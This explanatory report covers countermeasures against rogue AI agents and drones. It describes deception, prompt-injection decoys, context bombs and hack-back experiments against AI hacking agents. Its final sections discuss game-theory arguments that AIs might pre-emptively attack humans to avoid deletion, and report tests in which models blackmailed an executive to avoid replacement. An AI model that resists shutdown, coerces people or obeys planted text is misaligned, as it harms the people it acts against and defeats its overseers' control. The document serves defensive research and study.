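# Countering harmful autonomous systems by deception, hacking and destruction, and how such responses escalate

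## What is being countered, by whom and by what means

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include some drones and AI agents, which are AI models joined to software that lets them use tools, accounts and computers to pursue a task. Whoever runs such a system can usually turn it off, but sometimes the operator cannot or will not. For example, an agent may be breaking into a network when nobody knows whose it is, a hostile drone may be approaching a base, or a government may fear a rival state's AI project that the rival does not intend to stop. Outsiders can then intervene in three ways. They can deceive the system by giving it false information so that it acts wrongly, wastes effort or reveals itself. They can use soft hacking, which stops or redirects the system through its software or its access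 to other computers and leaves the equipment intact. Or they can destroy the hardware. All three are countermeasures, and any of them can provoke a reaction from the system, its owner or a state.

In a hypothetical case, an AI agent starts trying leaked passwords on the client portal of a twelve-person bookkeeping firm in Leeds on a Saturday night. It gets into one account and begins copying tax records. The traffic comes from rented servers in Rotterdam, and the firm doesn't know who rented them. The renter is a marketing company in Toronto, whose staff told the agent to draw up a list of small businesses with money to spend and then went home for the weekend. Nobody at the company authorized a break-in, so this is a rogue agent, meaning one that acts outside what its operator authorized, whatever the cause.

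### The parts of an agent and of a drone

The agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and predicts what text should follow. The model cannot copy a file by itself. It needs a second piece of software, the harness, which connects it to files, accounts and tools and, as Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* explains, determines what actions the agent can take. The two work in a loop. The harness sends the model the task and what the agent has found so far, the model returns a next step, such as opening a page or running a command, and the harness carries out that step and includes the result in the next request. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with the American, British, Canadian and New Zealand cyber agencies, adds to these parts a memory, outside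 data sources, and privileges, meaning the permissions and secret keys that let the agent into other services. Some agents can also start sub-agents to handle pieces of the task.

These parts are often in different places and belong to different people. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) treats as the default an arrangement in which the harness runs on computers the operator controls, while the model runs at a vendor such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The vendor receives each request over the internet and logs it against a customer's account. So the Toronto company holds the account, the vendor runs the model, and a hosting company owns the machines in Rotterdam. Any of the three could interrupt the agent by withdrawing its part.

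A drone carries most of the corresponding parts on board. Cameras and a satellite-navigation receiver supply its inputs, an onboard computer turns them into steering, and a battery or engine supplies the power. Many drones also keep a radio link to a pilot or control station, and this link is a weakness. NDU Press (2024) notes that jammers are useful on land, at sea and in the air because most drones rely on some kind of signal, though underwater craft rely more on sound than on radio. *Countering the Swarm* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2025), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes antennas that pick up control signals and can locate both the drone and its pilot. These antennas have less to detect when a drone needs no pilot. Other defenders use radar, or microphones that pick up the sound of the motor.

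### What each means acts on

| Means | Acts on | In an AI agent | In a drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Inputs | Web pages, files, messages, results of commands | Camera images, navigation signals |
| Soft hacking | Software and access | Harness, passwords and keys, vendor account | Onboard software, radio link |
| Destruction | Hardware | Servers, network equipment, power supply | Airframe, electronics, battery |

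The agent learns about the bookkeeping firm's network only from what the firm's own computers send back, so the firm can deceive it. The firm can plant a decoy, such as a fake computer, file or password. Employees have no reason to use the decoy, so any attempt to use it signals an intruder. The decoy also takes up time the agent could have spent on the real tax records.

At the mild end of soft hacking, the firm cancels the stolen password and ends the agent's session, all on its own equipment. The model vendor can also suspend the Toronto account. At the far end, a victim breaks into the computers that are attacking it, which is called hack-back. Jamming a drone's control link is also soft hacking because it cuts the drone off from its pilot without touching the airframe, although the drone may well crash as a result.

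Destruction includes kinetic strikes, which use physical force, for example from a missile or an armed drone, and high-power microwaves, which disable electronics without a projectile. Destroying a drone is a natural response but not a simple one. Defenders have to detect, locate, track and identify the drone, choose and use a weapon, and check the result, usually within minutes. Pettyjohn and Campbell conclude that no single capability defeats every kind of drone. Destruction makes much less sense against the agent in Rotterdam, because the servers may also be running many other customers' programs, the model is somewhere else, and anyone with a copy of the harness can start it again on another rented machine.

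Prompt injection does not fit neatly into the table. It is text that somebody places where an AI agent will read it and that the agent then treats as an instruction. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A job candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling a recruiter's AI scoring system to approve the application, and the system does. Writing in December 2025, David C wanted to correct the comparison that security staff often make with SQL injection, an older attack in which the attacker types database commands into a form on a web page. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by writing the query so that the database never treats what a user typed as a command. They cannot build the same barrier into a language model, because it receives instructions and data as one stream of text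 and only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers can make attacks less likely to succeed by training a model to favour its operator's instructions or by labelling outside material as data, but David C doubts that anything will remove the problem altogether.

Prompt injection is deception in method, because the defender puts misleading text among the agent's inputs and does not break into any system. Its effect can be soft hacking, because the agent begins to carry out a stranger's orders with its operator's permissions. Roughly, if the Leeds firm plants a false client list and the agent wastes an hour on it, the list is a decoy. If the list contains a sentence ordering the agent to stop, and the agent stops, the firm has taken some control of somebody else's program. The order may also fail, because an operator can install a filter that rewrites incoming text before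 it reaches the model, as Chocron and colleagues point out. The model would then never receive the order's exact wording.

### Who can act

The firm sees the harm most clearly but has the least power over its source. It can lock accounts, disconnect the portal, set decoys and complain to the hosting company. It could also try to hack back, at its own risk. The operator in Toronto could end the incident in a minute, but nobody there is awake. The vendor and the hosting company can each cut off a customer once they know which one is responsible. Canada, as the operator's government, can order the company to stop, demand its records and prosecute, which no private party can do. Britain, a foreign state to the operator, cannot give orders in Toronto or Rotterdam. It can ask the Canadian and Dutch authorities for help, or act without them, using its own government hackers or, at the extreme, force.

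How much the operator will help depends largely on whether it meant any harm, and often it did not. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) describes how to rebuild a reported incident offline, alongside a matched version that lacks only the suspected cause. The reported harm recurred in 89% of 108 replications. Most of the incidents with real-world harm involved no attacker, only an agent that missed an ordinary hazard while doing its task. Agents built on five current models still made the same mistakes in 18% to 33% of runs. Reported incidents are a skewed sample, because criminals do not report their own, so they cannot establish what share of all harmful agents have innocent owners, but they do show that a victim who assumes malice will sometimes be wrong.

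### Shutdown by the operator, and when it fails

An operator who meant no harm can normally just switch the agent off. Shutdown is quick, requires no hacking, and gives no third party a grievance. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise developers to build in live monitoring and a way to interrupt an agent mid-task. Telling the model to stop is not enough, because the harness (the software that runs it) may still hold working keys. Homeland Security News Wire recommends a "stand-down drill", in which an organization orders its agents to stop and then checks that they can no longer reach any system. It recommends running the drill on agents working as a team. Specialists interviewed for IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* suggest giving each agent its own identity, which the operator can revoke, and credentials that expire automatically.

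A kill switch lets a developer or operator quickly slow or halt an AI system. Members of the US Congress have proposed requiring one for the most powerful systems. Even a company willing to have one must decide whether the software vendor or the customer's head of IT may use it, and stopping the model may also stop services that people depend on. No single switch can stop all AI systems at once. Jason Rebholz, who runs a company that tracks AI agents, compared the idea of such a switch to shutting down the internet globally.

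Shutdown fails when nobody can find the operator. The Leeds firm sees addresses in Rotterdam and a list of stolen files. The vendor sees requests from a Toronto account but not what the agent did with the answers. Chocron and colleagues call this the observability gap. They cite the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where the victim and OpenAI investigated separately before anyone connected the attack to OpenAI's agents. In their remedy, which borrows from the decoy, an authorized body such as a police force places a distinctive marker where the agent will read it, such as an odd reference code in a support message. It notes the time and asks the vendor to search its logs for that code in that short window. A match identifies the account. In their tests, plain codes worked almost perfectly when the operator was not trying to hide. If the operator rewrites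 incoming text, they hide the marker in the meaning, for instance in an unusual combination of subject and tone, which the operator cannot remove without spoiling the agent's work. The method fails if the operator runs the model on its own machines, because then no vendor has a log.

An operator may also be known but unwilling to switch the system off, as with a fraudster whose agent is profitable or a government that uses one for espionage. The vendor or hosting company can still act, unless the operator also owns the model and the computers.

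The hardest failure arises when copies run beyond the operator's reach. If the weekend agent started sub-agents on other machines, the Toronto staff could stop the one they know about and leave the rest running. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) considers much graver cases, which have not happened, in which a system working against its makers leaves dormant copies on scattered devices and restarts when people relax their guard. Authorities must know where the hardware is before they can shut it down, as Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) observe in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. Once a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) reach criminals or the public, preventing their use becomes very hard.

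### How a countermeasure escalates

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict. The mildest form is adaptation, in which the system changes its behaviour to get round an obstacle. For example, the firm blocks the Rotterdam addresses and the agent comes back from others. An agent can do this without being hostile, simply because it has a task to finish and a step has failed. With drones, the owners often make the changes between flights. NDU Press notes that small aircraft can easily be given protective coatings or new tactics. Gruetzemacher's advice depends on whether the system is an adversary. If it works against each measure, he recommends a planned series of stronger steps. A failure without an adversary, such as a group of agents driving one another into a runaway loop, ends when somebody breaks the connection, so an automatic circuit breaker like those that halt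 trading on stock exchanges is enough.

A system that retaliates goes further than adapting. It harms the party that resisted it because of that resistance, and beyond anything its task requires. For example, an agent might wipe the firm's files after the firm ended its session. An observer may struggle to tell retaliation from adaptation, because the same act can serve either purpose. An agent that deletes the firm's logs could be retaliating or trying to hide the route it took, and the firm loses the logs either way.

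People can retaliate as well. If the Leeds firm hacks back, it breaks into machines that belong to a Dutch hosting company and may hold unrelated customers' data, and the hosting company will see only an intruder from Leeds. If a British agency disables the servers without asking, the Dutch government has grounds to object. Gruetzemacher expects that containing a system that has spread across borders will require either coordination or violating other countries' sovereignty. The Dutch government would probably do no more than complain to Britain, but between two states that already suspect each other of planning sabotage, the same action could provoke a counterattack.

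Choosing a response depends much on attribution, which means establishing which system, operator or state is behind an action. The firm cannot guess how its attacker will adapt without knowing what the attacker is. A prompt injection, for example, has no effect on a human intruder. To judge the danger of retaliation, the firm also needs some idea of what else the system controls and whether copies are running elsewhere. A response aimed at the wrong owner or government creates a new opponent without stopping the original one.

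Even a correct trace may lead to the wrong party. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe the "confused deputy", a trusted agent that an outsider manipulates into using its privileges for them. The logs then record a legitimate agent doing permitted things. The trail from Leeds might lead to a Toronto company whose agent somebody else had hijacked. The stakes are higher for governments. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises at RAND, an American research institute, in which participants played senior US officials during a massive cyberattack of uncertain origin. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI agent.

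## Experiments on deceiving AI attackers and hacking them back

Since late 2024, researchers and security companies have experimented with turning a network's replies against the AI agents that attack it. They mostly run the attacks themselves, on practice machines or in a cloud account set up for the purpose, which lets them compare the same agent's results with and without the defense.

### How planted text enters an attack

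When an attacking agent asks a server to list the files in a folder, the harness copies the server's reply into its next request to the model, along with the task and the record of earlier steps. The model chooses its next command based on all of this, including whatever the defender wrote. If a reply looks odd, the agent can only check it by asking the same network again.

Defenders have tried planting several kinds of text for an attacking AI agent to read. They can mislead the agent with a false log entry showing that an administrator has already repaired every known weakness, stall it with a long trail of promising folder names, or expose it with a decoy such as a fake password. They can also plant orders for it to drop the task or start a different one. Some defenders plant text about an unrelated subject that the model has learned to refuse, hoping it will stop working altogether.

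A passive defense changes only what the defender's own computers send out, so that the agent stops or keeps repeating the same steps. An active defense gets the agent to compromise the machine it runs on, so that the defender can control that machine. This is a form of hack-back, with the legal problems that brings, even though the attacker's own agent gives the defender access.

### Mantis and the first experiments

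*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes Mantis, a system that runs decoy services beside a machine's real ones. The decoys include a file server that accepts anonymous logins and a web login page with a well-known flaw. Mantis sends planted instructions only after an AI agent has broken into a decoy, which shows that the visitor is not a legitimate user who arrived by mistake. The researchers also found agents easier to steer once they had made some progress, especially when the planted instructions posed as the last step of the break-in. An ordinary screen does not display these instructions, so a person looking at the same reply does not notice them.

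In its passive mode, Mantis directs the agent to a "tarpit", a fake file server that creates new folders as fast as the agent opens them. The researchers never saw an agent turn back. Mantis can also increase the attacker's bill by listing thousands of folders at each level, since model vendors charge by the amount of text they process. The cost rose most for an agent whose harness resends its recent results in full, and least for one whose harness cuts off long replies. In active mode, the planted text leads the agent to run a command that gives the defender remote control of the agent's computer.

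The experiment used three publicly available hacking agents: PentestGPT (which the researchers adapted to run without a human), AutoPenAgent and HackingBuddyGPT. They ran on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, except HackingBuddyGPT, which worked only with GPT-4o. The targets were three practice machines from Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises. The researchers ran every combination of agent, model, target and defense ten times. In each run, the agent had 30 rounds to find a secret file, and it won if it did. The defender won only if the agent failed and either stayed in the tarpit or gave up control of its machine, so a run could end with no winner.

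Without Mantis, the agents found the file in 60% to 100% of runs, depending on the combination. With Mantis, they found it in fewer than 3% of 450 runs, and the defender won about 95%. Most of the defender's failures happened because the agent bungled its attack on the decoy login page and moved on to the real weakness, so it never received the planted text.

All three targets were in the "very easy" class. That was a fair choice, because any defense looks good against an agent that could not break in anyway, and the best of the three agents failed every time on two harder machines with no defense. But the tests leave open how well Mantis would work against agents that can manage difficult break-ins, and by 2026 there are many of those.

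In the same month, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2024), in *The Best Defense is a Good Offense*, described a much wider range of defenses, with 11 strategies and 28 techniques for preventing, detecting or delaying an attack. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B the standing instructions of four hacking tools. They then showed each model a single reply containing planted text, and GPT-4o judged whether the text had worked. Later, they ran tests on machines they had built themselves. They compared prompt injection, in which the planted text gives an order, with what they called luring, in which it only makes some action look worthwhile. The defenses succeeded in 90% of cases at best. A single exchange is also a much easier test than a real attack, where everything else the agent has read can affect how it responds to the planted text.

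### Misinformation instead of orders

*Say Shibboleth* (2026), a paper on identifying the model and harness behind an attack, notes that these early methods rely on prompt injection, which developers increasingly train models and build harnesses to resist. The methods may not last, because every major developer is trying to fix this flaw, but resistance is still far from complete. The AI Now Institute, a research organization, found that text planted in a software library could get two widely used coding agents to run an outsider's code, with models as recent as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Those agents were checking the library for flaws, not attacking anyone, but like attacking agents they had to read text written by a stranger.

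False statements are harder to filter out than instructions, because an attacker has to believe something about the network to attack it. Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025) based their next set of defenses, in *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, mostly on misinformation. Of its 15 techniques, 11 rely on misinformation and only one requires prompt injection. The defender plants all the text in advance, in places such as logs, file names and web page comments, and the agent explores without knowing which items are false.

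Several small tests show why deceiving AI attackers works. The researchers gave PentestGPT a file server where one folder contained 250 more, each nested in the last, all with enticing names. The agent went to the bottom in all 20 trials. It tends to follow one lead to its end before trying another. In a different test, the researchers lured it into listing every file it could modify on a system. The list of more than 2,000 files stayed in the agent's history and made every later step about 60 times slower.

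Circular clues did even more damage. When several files each listed the next as the location of the password, the model recognized the loop but followed it again to "double check". After three loops, PentestGPT running on GPT-4o began reporting hidden files that did not exist, and after eight, it began reporting nonexistent passwords.

The researchers also found characters that a model reads differently from a person, for example because a screen does not display them. If a fake password contains one, the version the intruder later enters can show whether a human or a model copied it. This would help the Leeds firm attribute the attack.

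The defenses protected all 11 practice machines in full attacks, but the researchers assumed that no human steps in when the agent gets stuck. They reasoned that an attacker who must watch every run loses the speed that made the agent worth using. This assumption is reasonable for a criminal attacking thousands of firms at once, but much less so for a spy agency that cares about one target. When the researchers scored individual pieces of misinformation, they counted a success if the false claim entered the agent's notes, even though an agent can write down a false claim and still get in by another route. They argue that the underlying weaknesses will persist because they come from how developers design and train language models. Later experiments only partly support their argument, and the models they tested are now about two years old.

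### Taking over the attacker's machine

In the Mantis experiment, active defense was slightly more reliable than passive defense. A tarpit has to hold the agent for the rest of the run, while active defense can take over the attacker's machine once the agent runs a single wrong command. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* reached a similar result without prompt injection. Its planted text presented a command as something that would help the agent reach its goal, and all three hacking tools that Ayzenshteyn and colleagues tested ran untrusted code as a result. *Say Shibboleth* describes a later system, BlackSea, which leaves booby-trapped files on a decoy. When the attacker's machine runs one, the defender gains access to the machine and can collect evidence about who is behind the attack.

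These experiments show that a defender can trick an agent into opening a remote connection to the machine it runs on, but they provide much less evidence about what the defender would find there. Pasquini and colleagues counted a success as soon as the connection worked, and did not try to trace an owner or stop a campaign. They point out that a careful attacker can run the agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment with nothing of value in it. The Leeds firm would gain access to a rented server in Rotterdam. It might be able to stop that copy of the agent and might find the Toronto company's name, but a tarpit would have kept the same agent busy without a break-in at the hosting company.

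### Making a model refuse

Tracebit, a company that sells decoys for cloud accounts, has tested a way to use an attacking model's safety training against it. Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (July 2026) defines a "context bomb" as a short text that raises a subject the model or its vendor refuses to handle. Text about dangerous biology stopped the leading Western models. Tracebit used Chinese text on politically sensitive topics for Chinese models running at Chinese vendors. It mostly avoided text about hacking, because an agent that has already broken in has shown that it will hack.

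Tracebit built an Amazon cloud account with about 300 resources and ten possible routes of attack, and gave each agent a low-level login. It compared runs with no decoys to runs with one decoy, a fake stored secret that contained the planted text. Across 152 runs with five models, the share in which the agent gained full administrator control fell from 57% without the decoy to 5% with it. The share in which the agent completed at least one of the ten routes fell from 91% to 15%.

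| Model | Outcome | Clean account | With planted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Administrator control | 93% | 0% |
| GLM 5.2 | Administrator control | 64% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Any route completed | 90% | 0% |
| DeepSeek 4 Pro | Any route completed | 100% | 13% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Any route completed | 80% | 22% |

Finding text that worked took many attempts. A passage that triggered a refusal on its own usually failed in the middle of an attack, when the model's context held tens of thousands of tokens of other material. This is a good reason to discount tests that use a single exchange, including those from 2024.

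The method should fail against a model that does not refuse. Hobbyists and criminals can remove the refusals from a model whose weights are public, and Tracebit had not tested any of these "abliterated" models. Some refusals also come from the vendor's service rather than the model. In one Tracebit example, DeepSeek's service returned an error about risky content and the run ended. An attacker running the same model on his own computers would bypass that service. So the technique probably works best against people who rent a mainstream model and worst against those who have prepared for it. The defender's own AI agents may also read the text and stop, so Tracebit suggests choosing text aimed at models the defender does not use.

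The July comparison leaves it slightly unclear how much of the effect came from the planted text, because the clean account had no decoy. Tracebit's next experiment, *Making attacking agents pay* (October 2026), fixed this by putting ordinary decoys in the baseline account. It then added nine techniques, separately and together, and widened the meaning of "context bomb" to cover false documents, fake attack routes and time-wasting puzzles. The 773 test runs covered seven models, with about ten runs for each model and set-up and a two-hour limit. Tracebit excluded runs that ended in a refusal, a block by the vendor or a technical fault. The results therefore measure the effect of deception rather than safety training, which makes them more relevant to models that no longer refuse.

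Agents reached at least one objective in 70 of 71 runs with ordinary decoys alone, and in 13 of 70 runs with all nine techniques. Four of the models (Kimi, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-5.6 Cyber) reached no objectives in 40 runs with all nine. OpenAI's Astra still reached at least one in 8 of 10, but its average time rose from 9 minutes to 81 and its average cost from $5.55 to $21.77.

The most effective single technique Tracebit highlights was a fake security report that labelled the real targets as decoys. On its own, it cut successful runs by the same four models from 39 of 40 to 2 of 40. Some agents believed the report and left real weaknesses untouched. Delaying agents was less useful. Encrypted files that the agent had to crack made GLM 5.3 take almost eight times as long to reach its first objective, but the model still reached an objective in all ten runs. Tracebit concedes that some attackers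 have plenty of time and money and can run many attempts at once.

The two experiments' results on strong models seem to conflict. In July the most capable attackers lost the most, but in October Tracebit reported that more capable models are harder to deceive. This is probably because the experiments tested different weaknesses. The July text exploited refusals, which leading Western companies train into their models thoroughly. The October text had to convince the model of something false, and Astra was evidently better than the others at working out what was true. Tracebit also expects its techniques to end up in the text that developers use to train new models.

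Tracebit sells the decoys it tested, chose the attacks, built the account and scored the runs. It calls itself "naturally biased", but it has published its planted text, so others can check part of the work. The drop from 70 successes in 71 runs to 13 in 70 is too large to be luck. The bigger concern is that it may not carry over to a real company's network, where nobody arranged the targets and the attackers have read Tracebit's research.

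### Agents that recognize a trap

In a preprint, *Honeyquest for LLMs*, Prinos, Brush and Denton of the security company Horizon3.ai tested whether AI agents leave suspected decoys alone, as a skilled human might. The company's white paper, *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), reports the results. The researchers showed 21 models from 10 providers 174 samples of information an attacker might collect, such as file listings and web server replies. Some lines were harmless, some pointed to real weaknesses, and some were traps. The models marked the lines they would attack. This produced 10,962 decisions, or three per model per sample, which the researchers compared with the answers of 47 human attackers in an earlier study.

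The models chose to attack the traps 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for the humans. Incompetence alone does not explain this, because the models were also better than the humans at finding real weaknesses (77.6% against 44%). More surprisingly, recognizing a trap barely helped. When a model's written reasoning identified a trap, the model still attacked it 73% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned the trap in its reasoning 98% of the time and still attacked in 73% of cases. Llama 4 Maverick noticed only 10% of the traps and attacked 68%.

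Horizon3.ai concludes that decoys are good for detecting AI attackers but poor at distracting them. Traps reduced the humans' attacks on real weaknesses by 22%, but did not clearly reduce the models' attacks, because a model would usually mark both the bait and the real weakness. This need not contradict Tracebit's success with the fake report. Bait adds another target, and an agent with enough time can attack every target, whereas a report that calls the real target a decoy gives the agent a reason to skip it.

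The main limitation is that *Honeyquest for LLMs* was a questionnaire. Choosing a trap on a questionnaire has no consequences, whereas triggering one in a live attack can end the operation. A model that writes "possibly a trap, but worth probing" may be making a sensible choice if nobody has told it that an alarm matters. Horizon3.ai presents the results to security managers as a reason to use more decoys, and claims that greater capability does not make models resistant. But in its own figures, newer versions took the bait less often. Claude Opus fell from 92% in version 4.6 to 77% in 4.7 and 73% in 4.8, and GPT fell from 82% in version 5.4 to 72% in 5.5. Two model families are weak evidence of a trend, but the decline is in the same direction as Tracebit's October result.

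The white paper offers some evidence on models with weaker safety controls. Two of its 21 models were small ones that developers had specialized for security work and that anyone can run privately. They rarely mentioned traps in their reasoning, and they took the bait 72% and 63% of the time. A fake password may therefore still catch an attacker whose model is unaffected by text designed to make it refuse.

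AI hacking agents recognize decoys much better when they are told what to look for. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) compared two versions of the same agent that differed only in the prompt, one of which explained the known signs of several widely used decoy systems. Across 1,544 attack reports, covering three models and eleven network layouts, the uninformed version identified 19% of the decoys and the informed version 97%. The informed version rarely mistook real services for decoys, with a false-alarm rate of 0.7%. Both versions had seen nearly identical evidence, so the uninformed agents lacked the knowledge to interpret it. *Rouxii* also showed that an attacker who recognizes a decoy can sometimes disable it or corrupt the information it collects.

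This is a problem for anyone who installs a standard decoy and leaves it unchanged, since an attacker can counter it with a few paragraphs of text. It is less of a problem for a decoy with no published signs, such as a fake client list that the Leeds firm wrote itself. Rouxii also had to probe the decoys before it could identify them, and a probe may be enough to raise an alert. The questionnaire results also show that identifying a decoy is a different task from deciding what to do about it.

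Suspicion can help the defender. *Context bombs* (Cox, 2026) reports that in an earlier Tracebit test with ten models, agents warned of possible deception were significantly less likely to reach the worst outcomes. Similarly, Cordeiro and colleagues cite a study of 130 professional security testers who made less progress when told that deception might be present, even when they could not tell which items were fake. Defenders do not write the attacker's prompt, as Cox notes, but if attackers start warning their agents about decoys, some of those agents may become too cautious to do much damage.

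### The chance of touching a decoy

Decoys that rarely fool an agent can still detect it, because an attack involves many steps. Suppose an agent takes 40 steps and has a 5% chance of touching a decoy at each one, independently of the others. The chance that it avoids every decoy is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%, so the chance of detection is about 87%. In general, the chance of detection is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance of touching a decoy at each step and n is the number of steps. If a better model halves p to 2.5%, detection falls only to about 64%. The defender would expect to miss most 40-step attacks only if p fell below about 1.7%.

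The steps in a real attack are not independent, which can greatly change the chance of detection. An agent that recognizes one decoy will probably recognize others of the same make. Suppose that half of all agents have a 10% chance of touching a decoy at each step, and the other half know the signs and never touch one. The average is still 5%, but detection falls from 87% to about 49%, because nearly all of the first group touch a decoy and none of the second group do. Adding a different kind of decoy, which the second group does not recognize, would help more than adding copies of the same one, which would make little difference.

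Dependence between steps can also help the defender. If a network has 40 files, two of them decoys, and an agent opens each file once, each step has a 5% chance of opening a decoy, but the agent is certain to open both by the end. Thorough agents that read every stored password are therefore easier to catch than the simple formula suggests.

The calculation also leaves out timing. If the steps are independent and each has a 5% chance of triggering an alert, the chance of an alert doesn't pass 50% until the 14th step, and by then the agent may already have the tax records. At 2.5% per step, it takes 28 steps. In the earlier Tracebit test, the strongest models took a critical action within 14 minutes on average, and decoys gave the defender a head start of about eight minutes. On a Saturday night, the Leeds firm would need its system to lock the account automatically, because nobody would read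 the alert until Monday.

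## Whether AI systems retaliate when people resist them

Anyone who blocks or deceives an AI agent runs some risk of provoking it. Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, have made the most detailed argument that this risk is serious, but their argument concerns systems more capable than the agent in Rotterdam.

### A game between humans and AIs

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) consider AIs that have goals partly in conflict with people's, can plan around people's reactions, and have "moderate power", meaning they have some chance of escaping human control but can't be sure of winning a fight. Under current law, the company that built such an AI owns it and may delete or retrain it at will. The company will usually want to, because an AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is worth less than a replacement whose goals overlap by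 80%. The AI can't achieve its goals once deleted, so it has a reason to resist. Police and governments would side with the company, so the AI has a reason to disable them too.

In the model, humans and AIs are two players who each choose once whether to "attack" or "ignore" the other. Humans attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. AIs attack by doing anything that stops humans from pursuing their goals. An attacker aims to disable the other player permanently, because an opponent that recovers will retaliate. A player that chooses to ignore the other pursues its own goals and leaves the other alone.

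| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | AIs 1,000; humans 1,000 | AIs 5,000; humans 0 |
| AIs ignore | AIs 0; humans 5,000 | AIs 3,000; humans 3,000 |

If humans attack, AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore them, AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring humans. AIs therefore do better by attacking in both cases, and the same is true for humans. Both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if they had ignored each other. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and mutual attack is its only Nash equilibrium, the only outcome where neither side could do better by changing just its own choice. The result depends only on the order of the payoffs. That order assumes that a winner can take what the loser would have used, that fighting destroys resources (more so if both sides fight), and that attacking is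 better than having to defend.

Strictly, this is a model of pre-emption. The players choose at the same time, so the AIs attack because they expect to be attacked, whether or not anyone has provoked them. The threat of punishment doesn't deter an AI that already expects deletion, because it has nothing more to lose. Salib and Goldstein exclude today's systems from the model as "low-power" because their owners can turn them off.

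### How trade is supposed to keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein think the obvious remedy, promising AIs that nobody will delete them, is too fragile. For the promise to work, an obedient AI must get more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and humans must keep more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. The table values an unopposed attack at 5,000, which is enough for both. If it were worth only 3,999, no division would meet both conditions, even though the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma. Humans could also break the promise later, and would be tempted to if they expected AIs to grow stronger.

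Instead, they propose giving AIs the rights that corporations have to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. A grand contract not to fight would be unenforceable, because the winner of a fight would leave no court to enforce it. But courts could enforce small bargains, for example one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time. In the model, each trade gives each side a payoff of 3, so after 1,667 trades each has 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking. Mutual attack is still an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack should attack first, but peace becomes an equilibrium too and is better for both sides. Granting the rights would also signal that humans intend to trade.

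The calculation ignores discounting, which means counting future gains for less than present ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just require more trades, but this is too optimistic. If every trade has a 0.1% chance of being the last, the expected total is 3 ÷ 0.001, or 3,000, however long the game might last. For the total to exceed 5,000, the chance has to be below 0.06%. These figures are only illustrative, but an AI that expects its maker to replace it within months has much less reason to be patient.

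Another objection is that advanced AIs may not want anything humans can offer. Salib and Goldstein reply with comparative advantage, the principle that it can make sense to hire somebody worse than you at a job if your own time is worth more elsewhere. An AI short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers, even if it could do the work better, and save its chips for something it values more. They concede that this fails if the AI is short of energy. People need energy to live, so the AI would then do better to seize the power supply.

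Owning property could also make AIs rich enough to win a war against humans. The proponents of AI property rights reply that even a likely winner may prefer trade. If a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning the rest, each could expect 40% on average from fighting, so both would accept a peaceful split that gave them more than 40%. The proponents would still deny AIs any right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private. They also accept that trade would not restrain an AI so powerful that it would lose almost nothing in a war.

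*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that humans could no longer enforce any arrangement once AIs surpassed them. It also notes that developers cannot reliably read their systems' goals, and that AIs have no reason to think humans care about their welfare and no recourse when humans cheat. Contract rights would give AIs some recourse, but only while courts could still make both sides comply. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that AIs own their weights and computers, and addresses why a superintelligent system would stay loyal once it had those rights. Part of its answer is that AIs would want a legal order to protect them from one another.

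Whether the game applies depends on whether an AI gains from a fight. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) defines Δ as the AI's payoff from confrontation minus its payoff from peace. If Δ is negative, the AI does best by cooperating with humans who trust it. If Δ is zero or positive, conflict is the only equilibrium. Salib and Goldstein assume that an unopposed attack is worth more to the AI than peace, although they acknowledge that other games are possible. For an agent compiling a list of small businesses, Δ is surely negative, because attacking the Leeds firm's staff would not help it compile the list. But an agent may not reason this sensibly, so its actual behaviour matters.

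### Tests in which a model faces shutdown

In the best-known test, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues gave 16 models from several developers access to the email of a fictional company. The model read that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. It also had a goal that its replacement would not share. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Either the threat of replacement or the conflict of goals alone was enough to produce harmful behaviour in some models. This behaviour almost disappeared when the researchers removed both.

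This was coercion to prevent a shutdown, and it did not require a wish for revenge. It still matters to anyone planning a countermeasure, because the executive had only decided to switch off a program. Salib and Goldstein argue that AIs already resist attempts to change them, citing earlier tests in which models deceived people to protect a goal.

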